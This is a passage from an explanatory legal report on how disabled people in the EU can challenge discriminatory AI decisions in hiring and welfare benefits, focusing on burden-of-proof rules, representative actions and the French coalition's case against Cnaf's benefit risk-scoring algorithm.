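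An employer's refusal to explain its decision is not enough to prove such a case, but it can help to shift the burden of proof. The AI Act may make a refusal more damaging, because a job applicant assessed with high-risk software will have a right to an explanation under Article 86, which Meister did not have. A court could reasonably be more suspicious of an employer that withholds information it is legally required to give.

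Directive 2000/78/EC codifies the burden-of-proof rule for disability. Once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the other side has to disprove it. But the directive covers employment and vocational training, and Article 3(3) excludes payments from state social security and social protection schemes, so it does not help the benefit claimant. In 2008 the Commission proposed a wider directive that would have covered social protection, but member states have never agreed on it.

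A disabled person therefore has better protection in EU law against a biased hiring test than against a biased benefits decision, although losing a disability benefit may do more harm. The benefit claimant has some alternatives:

- **National equality law.** Many countries prohibit disability discrimination by public bodies and shift the burden of proof in these cases too.
- **The European Convention on Human Rights.** Its ban on discrimination covers many welfare benefits. In *D.H. and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2007), a case about Roma schoolchildren, the European Court of Human Rights accepted statistics as enough to make the government justify itself.
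- **The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights.** Its ban on disability discrimination binds national authorities only when they are implementing EU law. The claimant could argue that an agency is doing so when it processes his data under the GDPR, and perhaps later when it uses AI under the AI Act.

The claimant may not always need a formal shift in the burden of proof. Administrative courts in many countries investigate the facts themselves and can order an agency to produce its file. A judge who asks why the agency refused the claim and receives only a score may well cancel the refusal for lack of reasons, without considering discrimination.

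Two other legal reforms will not help him much. In 2025 the Commission dropped its proposed AI liability directive, which would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. A new Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Its rules on disclosure and presumptions help people injured by complex products, but it covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, not discrimination or the loss of a benefit.

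### Actions on behalf of many people

A single refused claimant has little evidence and may have little money, but an organisation that represents hundreds of claimants can collect their refusals, compare them and pay an expert.

Article 110 of the AI Act added the Act to the list of laws covered by the EU's directive on representative actions, Directive (EU) 2020/1828. The change took effect on 27 July 2026. The directive lets approved organisations ask a court to stop an infringement and, where appropriate, to order compensation or other redress.

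However, the directive protects consumers against traders. It could help bank customers whose credit applications were scored by a system that breached the AI Act. It probably would not help someone who applies to the state for a disability benefit, because the applicant is not acting as a consumer and the agency is not acting as a trader. The applicant would have to rely on national rules that let associations challenge public authorities, which vary between countries. In France, associations have already used such rules to bring a major case about benefits software.

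### The French challenge to a risk score

Cnaf, the French national family allowances fund, gives each recipient's file a risk score that helps local offices choose whose benefits to check. Local offices also check files in which they find inconsistencies (Cnaf, 2026). The score does not decide claims, but a check can lead to reduced payments or a demand for repayment, and the investigation itself can be stressful for someone who depends on the money.

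Cnaf reported that local offices carried out 29.2 million checks in 2025 and detected more than €508 million in fraud, up from €449 million in 2024. These figures cover all methods of checking, so they do not show how much fraud the system's score helped to find.

In October 2024 a coalition of 15 organisations challenged the score before the Conseil d'État. La Quadrature du Net's *Application instituting proceedings* (2024) lists the digital rights group as the first applicant. The others included Amnesty International France and APF France handicap, a disability organisation. The coalition had asked Cnaf to stop scoring recipients. Cnaf did not reply, which counted as a refusal under French law, and the coalition asked the court to annul that refusal.

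The organisations are challenging the decision to use the system, so they do not have to show why it selected a particular person. This avoids much of the difficulty an individual claimant faces.

One of their two main arguments is that the score breaches Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts automated decisions. Cnaf can answer that its inspectors carry out the checks and decide what to do about the results. But according to minutes published by Cnaf (2025), its own ethics committee warned of a "real risk" that the score could count as an automated decision despite human involvement, if it was decisive. The minutes also record that the debate could hardly avoid the subject of selecting files at random.

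The other argument is direct and indirect discrimination. According to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), receiving disability benefits raises a person's score. Cnaf might justify this if recipients' circumstances change often, so that their files contain more errors. But errors are not fraud, and a benefit with complicated rules will produce more of them through no fault of the recipient, so a disabled person could face more checks because the rules are hard to follow.

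Cnaf at first refused to release the code of the algorithm it was using. On 15 January 2026 it published the source code of a new version, which it had begun using that month and describes as more transparent. La Quadrature du Net welcomed the publication but argued that transparency alone was not enough.

An internal Cnaf study from 2025 may matter more than the code. The coalition obtained it and sent it to the court in December 2025. According to La Quadrature du Net, Cnaf recognised in the study that the algorithm had discriminatory effects. A study of results can show who ends up under investigation, whereas code shows which factors raise a score. An authority with the powers in Article 74 of the AI Act could demand similar evidence from a provider, without waiting for someone to obtain a copy.

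The new version has also complicated the case. The refusal the organisations are challenging dates from 2024, when Cnaf was still using a model from 2018. La Quadrature du Net (2026) told the court in February that the internal study had covered both models. The group had asked Cnaf for the old model's code on 28 January and had not yet received a reply. Vendors and agencies often update their software, so anyone who challenges an AI decision should ask early for the version in use at the time.

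Ten more organisations from France and elsewhere in Europe joined the case in January 2026, bringing the total to 25. France's Defender of Rights, the national ombudsperson and equality body, has given an opinion. The coalition wants the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice, whose interpretation would apply in every member state. The written stage was due to end in January, and La Quadrature du Net expected a public hearing in spring 2026. It is unclear whether the court has since ruled.

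The AI Act might not have made this case much easier. Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Cnaf could argue that its software does none of these things because it only chooses which files to check. The organisations could reply that a check is the first step towards reducing or reclaiming a benefit. If Cnaf's argument succeeded, the software would not be high-risk on that ground, and people selected for a check would have no right to an explanation under Article 86.
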